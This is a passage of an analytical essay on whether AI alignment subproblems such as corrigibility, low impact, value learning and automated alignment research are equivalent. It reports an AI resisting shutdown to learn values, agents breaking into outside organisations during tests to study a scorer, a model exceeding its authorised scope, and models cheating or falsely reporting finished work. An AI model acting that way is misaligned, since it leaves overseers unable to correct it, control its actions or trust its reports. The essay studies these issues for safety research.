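The robot waits because the person's decision gives it information. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised that a robot with another way to get the same information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* generalises this into an objection to deriving corrigibility from uncertainty about values.

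The blog post illustrates the objection with an AI that considers three theories equally likely: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer lunges for the off switch. The AI concludes that blue paperclips were wrong and now considers the other two theories equally likely. If each product is worthless under the other theory, making half of each will achieve 50% of the best possible result. If the AI expects that people would achieve 70% by pursuing what they really want after it is switched off, shutdown looks better than the mixture.

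But the AI can also avoid shutdown, find out which theory is true and act on it, which might achieve nearly 100%. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain. Making the uncertainty permanent would not help, because an AI that expects to learn nothing more from people will average over the remaining possibilities and act as if it had a fixed goal.

Russell objected that the example assumes its conclusion, because an AI would be sure that people want office supplies only if its programmers had given every other possibility a probability of zero. He added that an AI whose picture of human values was 0.1% off might still give people 99.9% of the possible benefit. Yudkowsky replied that any learning rule people currently know how to state would settle on values far from human ones, even after the AI had seen all the evidence. According to the blog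 post, they disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem partly supports Yudkowsky, because an AI that starts with a bad assumption about how people's behaviour reflects their desires could stay wrong however long it watched them. The theorem doesn't show how large the remaining error would be, and Russell's position is reasonable if that error is small.

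Corrigibility does not reduce to value learning. If value learning succeeds completely, people have no need to correct the AI, but Yudkowsky said that this would solve a different problem, that of building an aligned Sovereign. If value learning fails, the AI will resist correction when people most need to correct it. Value learning gives a capable but limited system a reason to defer to people while they are still its best source of information, which may be enough for a household robot or for a few years of research.

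### Does corrigibility bring the rest?

Christiano hoped to go in the opposite direction, from corrigibility to everything else. He wanted to find a simple corrigible system and amplify it by breaking hard tasks into pieces it could handle. The system might be bad at understanding its users at first, but it would get better as it became more capable and would remain corrigible throughout.

Wei Dai doubted that such a system would be both safe and useful in the meantime. He argued that an assistant much worse than a human at understanding its user must either refuse many requests or make more mistakes than a human would, such as hacking a bank when asked to make money. Christiano replied that understanding the user is only one of many things that affect how dangerous an assistant is.

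Another participant argued that a corrigible AI has to recognise which decisions are important enough to check with its operator, and that it can't do this reliably unless it sees the world much as the operator does. Christiano answered that an AI that overlooks an important moral decision might destroy something valuable but would not be incorrigible for that reason. That seems right as a matter of definition, but it means that a fully corrigible AI can still make terrible mistakes.

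Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that in a version of the off-switch game, an agent can be corrigible without being beneficial on average, and vice versa. A corrigible agent with a careless operator might do more harm than good by carrying out every bad plan the operator fails to stop, and a beneficial agent might ignore a shutdown command the operator gave by mistake.

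Nayebi restates the usual formal standard for corrigibility, which Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. The agent must:

- shut down when asked
- not stop people from pressing the shutdown button
- not try to get the button pressed
- ensure that any agents it builds also accept shutdown
- otherwise pursue its normal goal

None of these conditions specifies what the normal goal should be, so *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) starts with a given goal and converts it into one that accepts updates. The paper claims that its method satisfies every condition except the one about other agents, and offers an extension for that. If the method works, researchers can make progress on corrigibility before they know which values an AI should have.

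A proved solution to the formal problem of corrigibility may not solve the practical one. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) constructs agents that provably meet all five conditions, then describes a case in which such an agent is less corrigible than people would like.

Corrigibility therefore mainly gives people more chances to find and fix other problems, perhaps with the AI's assistance. How much this helps depends on whether they notice mistakes while they can still undo them.

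### Does limiting side effects require knowing values?

Some damage is permanent, so researchers have also looked for ways to make an AI avoid large side effects. In a LessWrong discussion of a low-impact oracle, one participant claimed that building it would take almost all the research needed to create a Friendly AI. In one version, the oracle sits in a sealed box and loses points for any predictable difference it makes to the outside world during the next hour. After half an hour, its operators destroy everything in the box except one small record, which they read when the hour is over.

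The penalty doesn't refer to human values, but it does refer to the inside of the box and to what would have happened otherwise. The participant who described this version doubted that anyone could define either for an AI. He also agreed that building a Friendly AI is mostly equivalent to building an AI that follows arbitrary goals. If so, the two projects are both hard partly because nobody knows how to make an AI reliably pursue any goal its builders specify. This would explain why the research overlaps, but the finished oracle would still not contain human values.

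A badly chosen penalty can also make an AI intervene more. Another participant imagined an oracle whose answer predictably causes a researcher to break up with a partner. If the oracle had to keep the world as it would otherwise have been, it might take extreme measures to reunite the couple.

A more recent impact measure, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary goals. The agent does not have to pursue these goals, but it loses points if an action changes how well they could be achieved. Nayebi extends the measure to agents that are unsure what state the world is in. With k auxiliary goals u₁ to uₖ, each scored from 0 to 1, the penalty is the average change in their expected scores:

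penalty = (1/k) × Σ |E[uᵢ if nothing happens] − E[uᵢ after the action]|

Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals, that its off switch works and that the building has power. It is now certain of both. If it moves a cabinet, it expects the power to stay on but sees only a 40% chance that anyone will still be able to use the switch. The penalty is the average change in these probabilities, (0.6 + 0) / 2 = 0.3.

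Calculating this doesn't require a theory of human values. However, the measure protects only things that affect the auxiliary goals. A robot that threw away a box of old family letters would leave both the switch and the power unchanged, so it would lose no points. Its builders could add a goal that involves preserving documents, but they would first have to realise that people care about them. They would not have to know how much letters matter compared with everything else. Limiting side effects may therefore require some knowledge of values, but much less than full-coverage Friendly AI does.

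Knowing all human values wouldn't solve the low-impact problem either, because a Friendly AI that knew them might transform the world to make people better off. There is one clear reduction here, though. Nayebi (2025) notes in a conference talk, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment*, that preserving the off switch is a special case of low impact, since a working switch can be one of the auxiliary goals.

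### Would interpretability be enough?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed using interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, to retarget a model's search. If a model contains a general procedure for finding ways to achieve a target, researchers might locate where the target is stored and replace it with a better one, such as the model's own concept of what people want, which they would not have to define themselves.

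Developers can reward a system for making a webcam image look a certain way. But in his exchange with Russell, Yudkowsky said they do not know how to point to the actual paperclips beyond the webcam and tell the system to make more of them. A researcher who could find the concept "paperclip" inside the system and connect it to the system's search would have a way to do this.

Retargeting works only if the model has a search procedure that researchers can separate from the rest of the model and whose target they can replace. The model must also contain the right concept, and researchers must be able to tell it apart from similar ones. "What the operator wants" and "what the operator will approve of" might look almost identical inside a model but lead to very different behaviour. Researchers would also have to ensure that later training did not change the target back.

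If all these conditions held, perfect interpretability could turn a good target into an aligned system, but developers would still have to choose the target. A team that wanted a task-directed AI might choose the concept of completing a task with few side effects. A team that wanted CEV would need a concept of what humanity would want on reflection, which the model might not have.

### All human values or a few safety values

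Nayebi mainly proposes giving an AI a small set of safety values instead of all human values. His argument against aiming for all of them comes from his 2025 paper *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, which studies how much people and AIs have to communicate before they agree.

The model contains N agents, some human and some artificial, and M tasks. For each task, the agents estimate a quantity between 0 and 1, such as how good the outcome is. They count as agreeing if, with probability greater than 1 − δ, their estimates differ by no more than ε. Most of the assumptions are generous. The agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and send messages without errors, and each knows how the others' information is divided up at the start. But they may begin with different beliefs.

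If each task has at most D possible states, O(MN²D + M³N⁷/ε²δ²) messages are enough for agreement. For one person, one AI and one task, this becomes O(D + 1/ε²δ²). The dependence on D is a problem because D can grow very quickly. For example, 30 independent yes-or-no facts about a situation produce more than a billion states. Nayebi also proves that in some cases any method needs at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits of communication, a minimum that doubles if the number of tasks doubles and quadruples if the number of agents doubles.

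To prove the minimum, Nayebi gives each agent a separate private number for each task and asks the agents to agree on a scaled version of the sum. Knowing an agent's number for one task reveals nothing about its number for another. This is nearly the opposite of FAI-completeness, because solving one problem doesn't help with the others. But the proof assumes the numbers are independent, and real values may not be. Someone who learns that a friend hates being lied to about money can guess how the friend feels about being lied to about his health.

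Nayebi concludes in a talk that aligning AI to "all human values" will not work. This claim is stronger than the theorem, which shows only that no method is efficient for every possible collection of tasks. Human values might have enough structure to make the problem easier. Guerzhoy made a similar objection to the claimed proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable.

The alternative in *Core Safety Values* is to give the agent five scores, in decreasing order of importance:

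- **Deference:** the agent gets 1 point for waiting for approval, and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
- **Switch access:** it loses points for changing the chance that the off switch works.
- **Truthfulness:** it gets 1 point if everything it says is true, and −1 otherwise.
- **Low impact:** it loses points according to the measure described above.
- **Usefulness:** it gets points for doing its task, but only within fixed limits.

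The agent multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The weights must be far enough apart that giving up a more important value for less important ones never raises the total. Suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the usefulness score lies between −1 and 1. If the agent acts without approval instead of waiting, it loses 2 × 10 = 20 points. It cannot gain anything for switch access, because waiting already gets the best possible score there. It could gain at most 12 points for truthfulness, 5 for low impact and 2 for usefulness. These add up to 19, which is less than the 20 it would lose, so it waits.

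Nayebi proves that with suitable weights, the agent's best policy in a single round is always to wait, tell the truth and preserve the off switch. This holds however irrational the person is, because the agent's deference no longer depends on learning from her decision. To prove that the agent also does more good than harm, he further assumes that the person switches it off whenever its plan looks worse than shutdown, and that being off is not harmful on average.

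A real system would have to learn these scores and would make mistakes. Nayebi bounds the chance of a safety failure in a single round at C × ε, where ε is the planning error plus four times the largest error in the learned total score. C is smaller when the safety margins between the weighted scores are wider. If C is 1 and ε is 0.01, the chance of failure is at most 1%. But ε depends on the largest error in any possible situation, including situations the developers never tested. Nayebi accepts that getting accurate scores remains a problem for machine learning.

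The guarantee for longer tasks is much weaker. It uses a discount factor γ, the value of a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. Each safety margin must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where the usefulness weight is first multiplied by its score limit. The margin for low impact is smaller than the weight for low impact, but the sum is more than four times that weight, so the conditions can hold only if γ is below 1/9. With γ = 0.1, the bound also includes a factor of 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 for three rounds, and more than a billion for ten. The agent might still behave safely over ten rounds, but the theorem gives little reason to expect that it will.

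*Core Safety Values* also contains a real reduction, from the halting problem to checking whether an agent is safe. For any program, one can build an agent that does nothing unless the program stops, and then does something catastrophic. A checker that could always tell whether an agent will ever misbehave could therefore tell whether any program will stop, which is impossible. This rules out a checker that works for every agent over unlimited time, but Nayebi shows that checking an agent for a limited number of steps is feasible.

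Overall, his results count against equivalence. The four safety scores do not require a full account of human values. They are also separate for good reason, since an agent that always waits for approval could still lie about the plan it wants approved.

### When narrow training has broad effects

Nayebi can score each safety value separately, but a language model has no separate part for each value, so training that changes one kind of behaviour may change others. Researchers can look for such links by training a model further on a particular set of examples (fine-tuning) and then testing it on something else.

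In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly well outside that task. For example, a model that has learned to give bad answers in one field might start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) investigates why the bad behavior spreads broadly but unevenly.

They first varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task without the broader damage. They found no strong examples of a model that learned the task equally well and scored better on broad alignment. They then looked at the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text. The activations a test question produced before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the model's answers would be afterwards. Finally, they compared how fine-tuning had changed the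 activations for the training examples and for the test questions, and found moderate to high overlap.

The overlap suggests that the narrow and broad misbehaviour share a cause inside the model. If so, some alignment failures are more closely linked than Nayebi's separate scores suggest. But the damage varies across kinds of behaviour, and it depends partly on how the model represented each question beforehand.

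Even if two problems have the same cause, fixing one may not fix the other. Suppose narrow fine-tuning makes a model give bad answers about both medicine and money, and developers then train it to give good medical answers again. This might reverse the change inside the model and fix both problems, or the model might learn to behave well only on medical questions. To find out, developers have to test its financial answers after the retraining, ideally without having trained it on any financial examples.

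Even if the repair did spread, that would not establish a reduction, because a reduction has to work with any correct solver. Reversing a harmful change in a language model may fix several faults at once, while a filter that blocks bad medical answers fixes only one. Whether solving one problem also solves the other would therefore depend on the solution developers used.

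## Whether partial solutions require dangerously capable AI

Fixing one fault in a language model leaves its other abilities as they were, so the model may still be able to do a great deal of harm. The risk corollary goes further, holding that anything close to a solution of one alignment subproblem carries all the risks of any AI. As far as capability is concerned, the argument for it has three premises:

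1. A solution to the subproblem is a running AI system.
2. The subproblem is AI-complete, so the system must be a general AI.
3. Every general AI is dangerous.

If all three are true, every complete solution is dangerous. But the corollary also covers near-solutions, which may need much less ability. For example, the 1965 program that usually chose the right meaning of ambiguous words was far from generally intelligent.

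### Theorems and methods

For complexity theorists, a solution to a problem is a program, but AI safety researchers also call a theorem or a method a solution. The off-switch proof by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, for instance, is a piece of mathematics and has no abilities. If alignment research is AI-complete, only a general AI could replace human researchers, but the theorems those researchers prove would still be harmless.

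A defender could correctly reply that a theorem protects nobody until someone builds an AI that uses it. But the danger then comes from the AI, which companies may well build with or without the theorem.

The first premise is more plausible for subproblems whose solution has to be a program. For example, working out what a shop manager means when she asks for fewer complaints takes a system that knows a lot about people, rather than a short proof.

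### Whether the system has to be general

OpenAI once planned to build an AI that could help with alignment research but was too narrow to be dangerous. *OpenAI's alignment plan is not S.M.A.R.T* calls this implausible, because people have called much easier problems AGI-complete and because research seems to require general reasoning. The first reason is weak, since people also called translation AI-complete, and a program that could only translate later matched professional translators on news stories. The second reason is better, because a researcher has to read papers, design experiments, write code and notice when a result looks wrong, and a system that could do all this would probably have to be fairly general.

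Useful abilities are also hard to separate from harmful ones. In his 2022 list, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Similarly, an AI that can find security flaws to repair them can find flaws to exploit.

But many partial solutions do not involve a powerful AI. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes training methods that made a model with about two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) less likely to give in to users' mistaken beliefs. That is tiny by 2026 standards. The same methods might fail on a powerful AI, so a defender of the corollary could argue that they are not close to a solution. But if only a fix that works on a powerful AI counts as a near-solution, then near-solutions involve powerful AI by definition, and we learn nothing from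 the corollary about the risks of looking for one.

### Whether generality is enough for danger

People have general intelligence, and one person of average ability with a laptop is not much of a threat to humanity. The danger from an AI depends on how far its abilities exceed people's, what it can connect to, how many copies are running and what it is trying to do. The third premise is therefore false as stated.

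A weaker version says that any AI powerful enough to protect the world from other AIs is dangerous. Yudkowsky defended this by pointing out that a sponge is safe, but building one doesn't stop a rival company from destroying the world six months later. He may be right, but people can solve an alignment subproblem without building a machine that protects the world.

Three events in 2026 involved models that were general, highly capable and usually well behaved in everyday use. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test's scorer worked, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had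 broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests showed that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

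These events partly support the corollary. Models that usually do what people want still harmed outsiders, and weaker models could not have done so. But "all the risks of any AI" is too strong, because the companies were able to investigate the break-ins afterwards, and OpenAI found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it. The harm also depended on what the models could reach from inside the tests. None of this shows that people could stop a much more capable system in time.

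### How much general research safety work produces

Even if a partial solution is harmless, the research behind it might help someone else build a dangerous AI. Gooen and Shovelain's 2015 post *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* models this by comparing the amount of research still needed to build an AGI with the amount still needed to build a Friendly AI. It assumes that whichever amount the world completes first decides whether the first AGI is friendly.

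The friendliness ratio is the remaining Friendly AI research divided by the remaining AGI research. Suppose 2,000 units of Friendly AI research and 20 units of AGI research remain, a ratio of 100. A paper that contributes 20 units of Friendly AI research and 1 unit of AGI research leaves 1,980 and 19 units, so the ratio rises to about 104. The paper makes it harder to finish the Friendly AI research before AGI is built, even though it contributes mostly to Friendly AI research.

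Gooen and Shovelain define a project's leakage ratio as the amount of AGI research it produces per unit of Friendly AI research. A project helps only if this ratio is below 1 divided by the friendliness ratio, so the limit is 0.1 if the friendliness ratio is 10. In their example, a mathematics paper with a leakage ratio of 0.09 is just acceptable, but a simulation of a rat's brain with a ratio of 0.17 does more harm than good.

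They also considered a group that wants to make sure Friendly AI comes first. If f is the friendliness ratio, l is the group's leakage ratio and G is the AGI research that everyone else produces each year, the group's yearly output of Friendly AI research must exceed:

f × G / (1 − f × l)

This assumes that nobody else does much Friendly AI research and that everyone works at a constant rate. With f = 10 and no leakage, the group must produce 10 times as much research as the rest of the world produces on AGI. With a leakage ratio of 0.05 it must produce 20 times as much, and with 0.09, 100 times as much. At 0.1 it cannot win, because each unit of its research sets it back as much as it helps.

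The model shows clearly why leakage matters, but nobody knows how to measure its units. It also assumes that people cannot make an AGI safe after building it. One participant in the discussion called this the most controversial assumption in the paper and hoped it was false.

Another participant, jessicat, instead saw Friendly AI research as reducing Friendly AI to an AGI problem. Researchers would first work out how to make a Friendly AI with an enormously powerful computer, then find a way to replace that computer with the abilities of an AGI. She expected the reduction to take less work than AGI itself and to leak little. But running the result would require AGI, and she thought that by then people would almost certainly be able to build an unfriendly one too. She proposed developing those last abilities in secret and using them soon afterward. In this plausible version of the capability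 worry, the solution is harmless on paper and the danger comes when people put it into practice.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, studied the related question of whether tests of AI safety measure anything different from general ability. They gave 26 chat models twelve ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. As each model's capability score, they used the single combination of test scores that best separated the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation. They compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on various safety tests. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means they are reversed. On every safety test, a higher score means a safer model.

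| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests in disguise | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
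| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The ordinary tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four safety tests were about as closely tied to capability as the ordinary tests were. Ren and colleagues found such a close tie in around half of the safety tests they examined. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety, and such tests make this easy to do.

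Ren and colleagues also list an argument they call "Alignment as AGI", which holds that if alignment means satisfying people's preferences, and people prefer smarter models, then complete alignment requires building AGI. They class this among the dubious intuitive arguments on the subject, but their MT-Bench result supports part of it, since a test that rewards whatever people prefer will reward intelligence. The argument doesn't apply to sycophancy, because the more capable models of 2024 tended to do worse on the sycophancy test.

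These correlations show that more capable models recognise moral considerations better, but not that teaching a model to recognise them makes it more capable at other things, so they are not leakage ratios. To measure leakage, researchers would have to change a model to improve its safety and then check whether its general ability had also improved.

Chen and colleagues made roughly this kind of measurement in 2026, though their aim was to catch methods that damaged a model. They reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models while largely preserving scores in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. Researchers can therefore improve at least some kinds of behaviour without relying on a gain in capability. The tests did not measure abilities outside those three areas, or how useful the methods would be to someone building a more capable AI.

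### Must the AI that aligns AI already be aligned?

In 2022 Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed giving much of the work of alignment research to AI. People would build a "minimal viable product" for alignment, an AI just good enough at this research to help with the rest of the problem. Rob Bensinger reported that Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with OpenAI's approach, which Bensinger described as a variant of "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI".

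The objection is that using AI to do alignment research is circular. If alignment research is AI-complete, only a general AI can do it as well as human experts. Such an AI might be dangerous unless it is aligned, and aligning it seems to require the research it was supposed to do.

Carlsmith gives the main reply in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. An AI that matches the best human researchers is much less capable than a superintelligence, so it is no harder to make safe and probably much easier. Once people have it, they can do research at the level of top experts much faster. Engineers similarly used less precise machine tools to make more precise ones. The plan would be circular only if the first AI needed every safety property it was meant to help achieve.

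*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan as a chain. Agent 0 helps people to show that Agent 1 is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden objective. Agent 1 then helps to show the same about Agent 2, and so on. This works only if Agent 0 is not scheming and each agent can do the research that the next one requires. People have to establish the first condition without help from a later agent, so the circularity objection still has some force there.

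The plan would be safer if AI could do alignment research before it could do anything dangerous. One critic doubted this and offered to bet on a related claim. He did not expect there to be more than three months in which AI could make a contribution to alignment comparable to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* but could not drive from New York to San Francisco without help. Winning the bet would not prove his doubt right, because an AI that can drive across a country isn't necessarily able to escape human control. Carlsmith expects that an AI capable of causing a loss of control would also be capable of alignment research at the level of top experts. He and the critic could both be right if the two abilities arrive at about the same time. AI could then help with alignment research, but people could not rely on it being too weak to escape their control.

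They could still check its work. Leike told 80,000 Hours that evaluating something is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. Carlsmith thinks this depends on the research:

- **Raising a number:** people can see at once whether a score has gone up.
- **Normal science:** experiments and mathematical proofs give people well-tested ways to judge a result.
- **Conceptual research:** people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right, as they do in philosophy, and their record at this is much worse.

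Much alignment research is normal science. Carlsmith suggests automating that part first and using it to improve people's ability to check the conceptual part.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Chen and colleagues, working through Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested the part of alignment research that is easiest to check. They built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten alignment failures to reduce, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. Five automated researchers worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, wrote a short paper proposing a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It then tried again, with access to the others' results. The rules banned copying answers from a stronger model.

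To score a method, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score it closed on each of three to five tests. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which rewards improvement on every test. For two tests, this is the square root of the product, so a method that closed 80% of one gap and 20% of the other would get √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. A method that closed none of the gap on one test would get zero, however well it did on the other.

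For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the automated researchers had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when the automated researchers optimised for a single test, the improvement did not generalise.

Twenty-eight human researchers each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The automated researchers beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct contest, because the humans had no chance to revise their ideas. The winning score was also the best of about 150 attempts on noisy tests, so luck probably inflated it.

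These experiments used a strong model to improve weaker ones, but delegation would eventually require weaker models to improve stronger ones. In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It had to address all ten failures at once, and Chen and colleagues rejected any solution that made one of them significantly worse. After about 60 hours, the best solution, which used only about 2,400 training examples, reached 65% on an automated audit of the model's behaviour, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was building on some alignment-related training that the early version had already received.

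The study is good evidence against the strongest version of the circularity objection. The automated researchers were general AIs with imperfect alignment, and they still produced useful alignment research. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, but none of these became a reported method. Opus 4.8 made the final judgement in each suspected case, so the count may leave out kinds of cheating that it doesn't recognise. Chen and colleagues also note that their automated researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection.

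The results cover only failures that people already know how to measure. A version on Anthropic's website has the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's "well-characterized" describes the finding better. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks. Leike himself, who remains optimistic, conceded in January 2026 that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*

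### Research that is hard to check

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that delegation could end in disaster even if no AI is scheming. Developers need an overall estimate of how likely a powerful model is to be safe before they release it. They can't get that estimate by releasing the model and observing the results, so they have to judge how much weight to give indirect evidence, and people are often bad at such judgements.

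Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If they all rely on one assumption that has a 30% chance of being false, the chance is 30%. Papers by copies of the same AI are especially likely to share assumptions, and people might not notice which ones.

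Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Current models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

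This is a more serious problem for delegation than the original circle. The first AI does not need to hold all human values, and it may not need to be completely honest if people can check what it produces. But when people cannot check its research, they have to trust the AI's judgement as well as its motives. Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to earn that trust. Developers could train the AI on similar tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over, or break hard questions into parts that people can judge. Both are still open research problems.

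An AI that can do alignment research can probably also help make AI more capable. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* warns that AI research assistants may speed up capability research more than alignment research. In Gooen and Shovelain's terms, the leakage would come from what people ask the assistant to do, and companies have strong commercial reasons to ask for capability research. Chen and colleagues expect the balance to get worse as alignment failures become harder to observe. Their experiments took 30 minutes each, but some failures may appear only after an agent has been working for days. Feedback on capability will probably remain easier to get.

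## Whether a nearly correct solution is nearly safe

An AI capable enough to be dangerous may still do no harm if its goals are good. The risk corollary therefore needs a premise about capability and a second premise that an AI with almost the right goals is no safer than one with badly wrong goals. If the second premise is true, people cannot make AI safe by gradual improvement, because every version before the last will have slightly wrong goals.

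### Approximate solutions to equivalent problems

A proof that two alignment subproblems are equivalent would not show whether a near-solution to one helps with the other. In complexity theory, this varies from problem to problem. An exact solver for vertex cover (the fewest points that touch every line) also solves independent set (the most points with no lines between them), but a good approximation to one may be useless for the other.

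In a drawing with 1,000 points, suppose 980 form 490 pairs, each joined by a line, and the other 20 have no lines. The smallest cover has 490 points, one from each pair. The largest independent set has 510, made up of the other point from each pair and the 20 unconnected points. The simple method from earlier adds both ends of every line it chooses, so its cover has 980 points. That is within its guarantee of twice the smallest size, but it leaves an independent set of only 20 points, about 4% of the largest.

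Other methods solve this drawing easily. But unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee finding an independent set at least half the size of the largest one in every drawing, as Trevisan explains in *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2004).

Approximation carries over better in the other direction, from independent sets to covers, although it takes extra work. Suppose the drawing has only 10 pairs and 980 loose points, so the largest independent set has 990 points and the smallest cover has 10. An independent set of 981 points is within 1% of the largest, but the 19 points left over make a cover almost twice as large as necessary. Har-Peled (2023), in *Approximately*, describes a fix that he credits to earlier researchers. The method first sets aside points that are easy to deal with, such as the loose ones, until any cover of the rest must contain at least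 half of the remaining points. An independent set within 1% of the largest then leaves a cover within 1% of the smallest.

Sometimes finding a near-solution takes hardly any of the ability needed to find a solution. Cook's proof turns any problem in NP into a list of conditions, and Trevisan notes that it is always easy to find values that meet all but one of them. Meeting all of them is as hard as any problem in NP. In the early 1990s, researchers found a different conversion, which produces lists where either some choice of values meets every condition or every choice fails at least a fixed fraction of them. When a list can be fully met, finding values that fail less than that fraction is as hard as finding values that meet every condition.

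A claim about near-solutions therefore needs its own argument, even if the problems are equivalent. We need to know how much harm a small error in an AI's goals would do.

### The fragility of value

The best-known argument that small errors are disastrous comes from Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile*. He claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals in detail. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind values the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but doesn't care whether the discovery or the friend is real. A third makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky is not sure such a mind is possible.

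He does not expect a superintelligence to notice the omission and repair it. Human boredom is a product of evolution, and most minds that maximise something would explore only as much as was efficient, then repeat the best option they found. He accepts that losing some values would not ruin everything, but claims that more than one value is essential in this way.

The wiki entry *Complexity of value* compares the fragility of value to dialling a phone number. Getting nine of ten digits right does not connect you to someone who is 90% similar to your friend. Telephone systems ignore how close a number is, but in other cases a small error can have a small effect. For example, a soup with nine of its ten ingredients right may be slightly bland.

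Yudkowsky's examples are better evidence, but they depend on how much the mind controls. Endless repetition is a catastrophe if one mind decides what happens everywhere, because nothing else is left to add variety. If a man with no sense of boredom controlled only his own evenings, he would watch the same film every night, but the repetition would not extend to anyone else's life.

Carlsmith points out that the usual theoretical arguments for fragility also apply to differences between people. If slightly wrong values lead to a worthless future under extreme optimisation, a future that one person optimised without limit might be nearly worthless to her neighbour. AIs may differ from people much more than people differ from one another, so this does not refute the argument. But anyone who accepts the conclusion for AIs and finds it implausible for neighbours has to explain why the two cases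 differ.

### A goal with something missing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled this kind of omission mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point she can have more of one attribute only by accepting less of another. She cannot list everything she cares about, so she gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of the attributes.

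Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal will be at its minimum. If one of them were higher, the robot could get a better score by lowering it slightly and spending the freed resources on something in its goal.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They include only the first two in the system's goal because these are easier to measure. The total value rises at first, then levels off and falls quickly. The same thing eventually happens whichever two attributes they choose.

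A smaller example shows how much the damage can vary. Suppose only two attributes, a and b, share a budget of 10. The robot's goal includes only a, so the robot keeps moving resources from b to a. The table compares two ways the person might value the result, using natural logarithms.

| a | b | Value if √a + √b | Value if log a + log b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
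| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 3.19 | −4.61 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | No lower limit |

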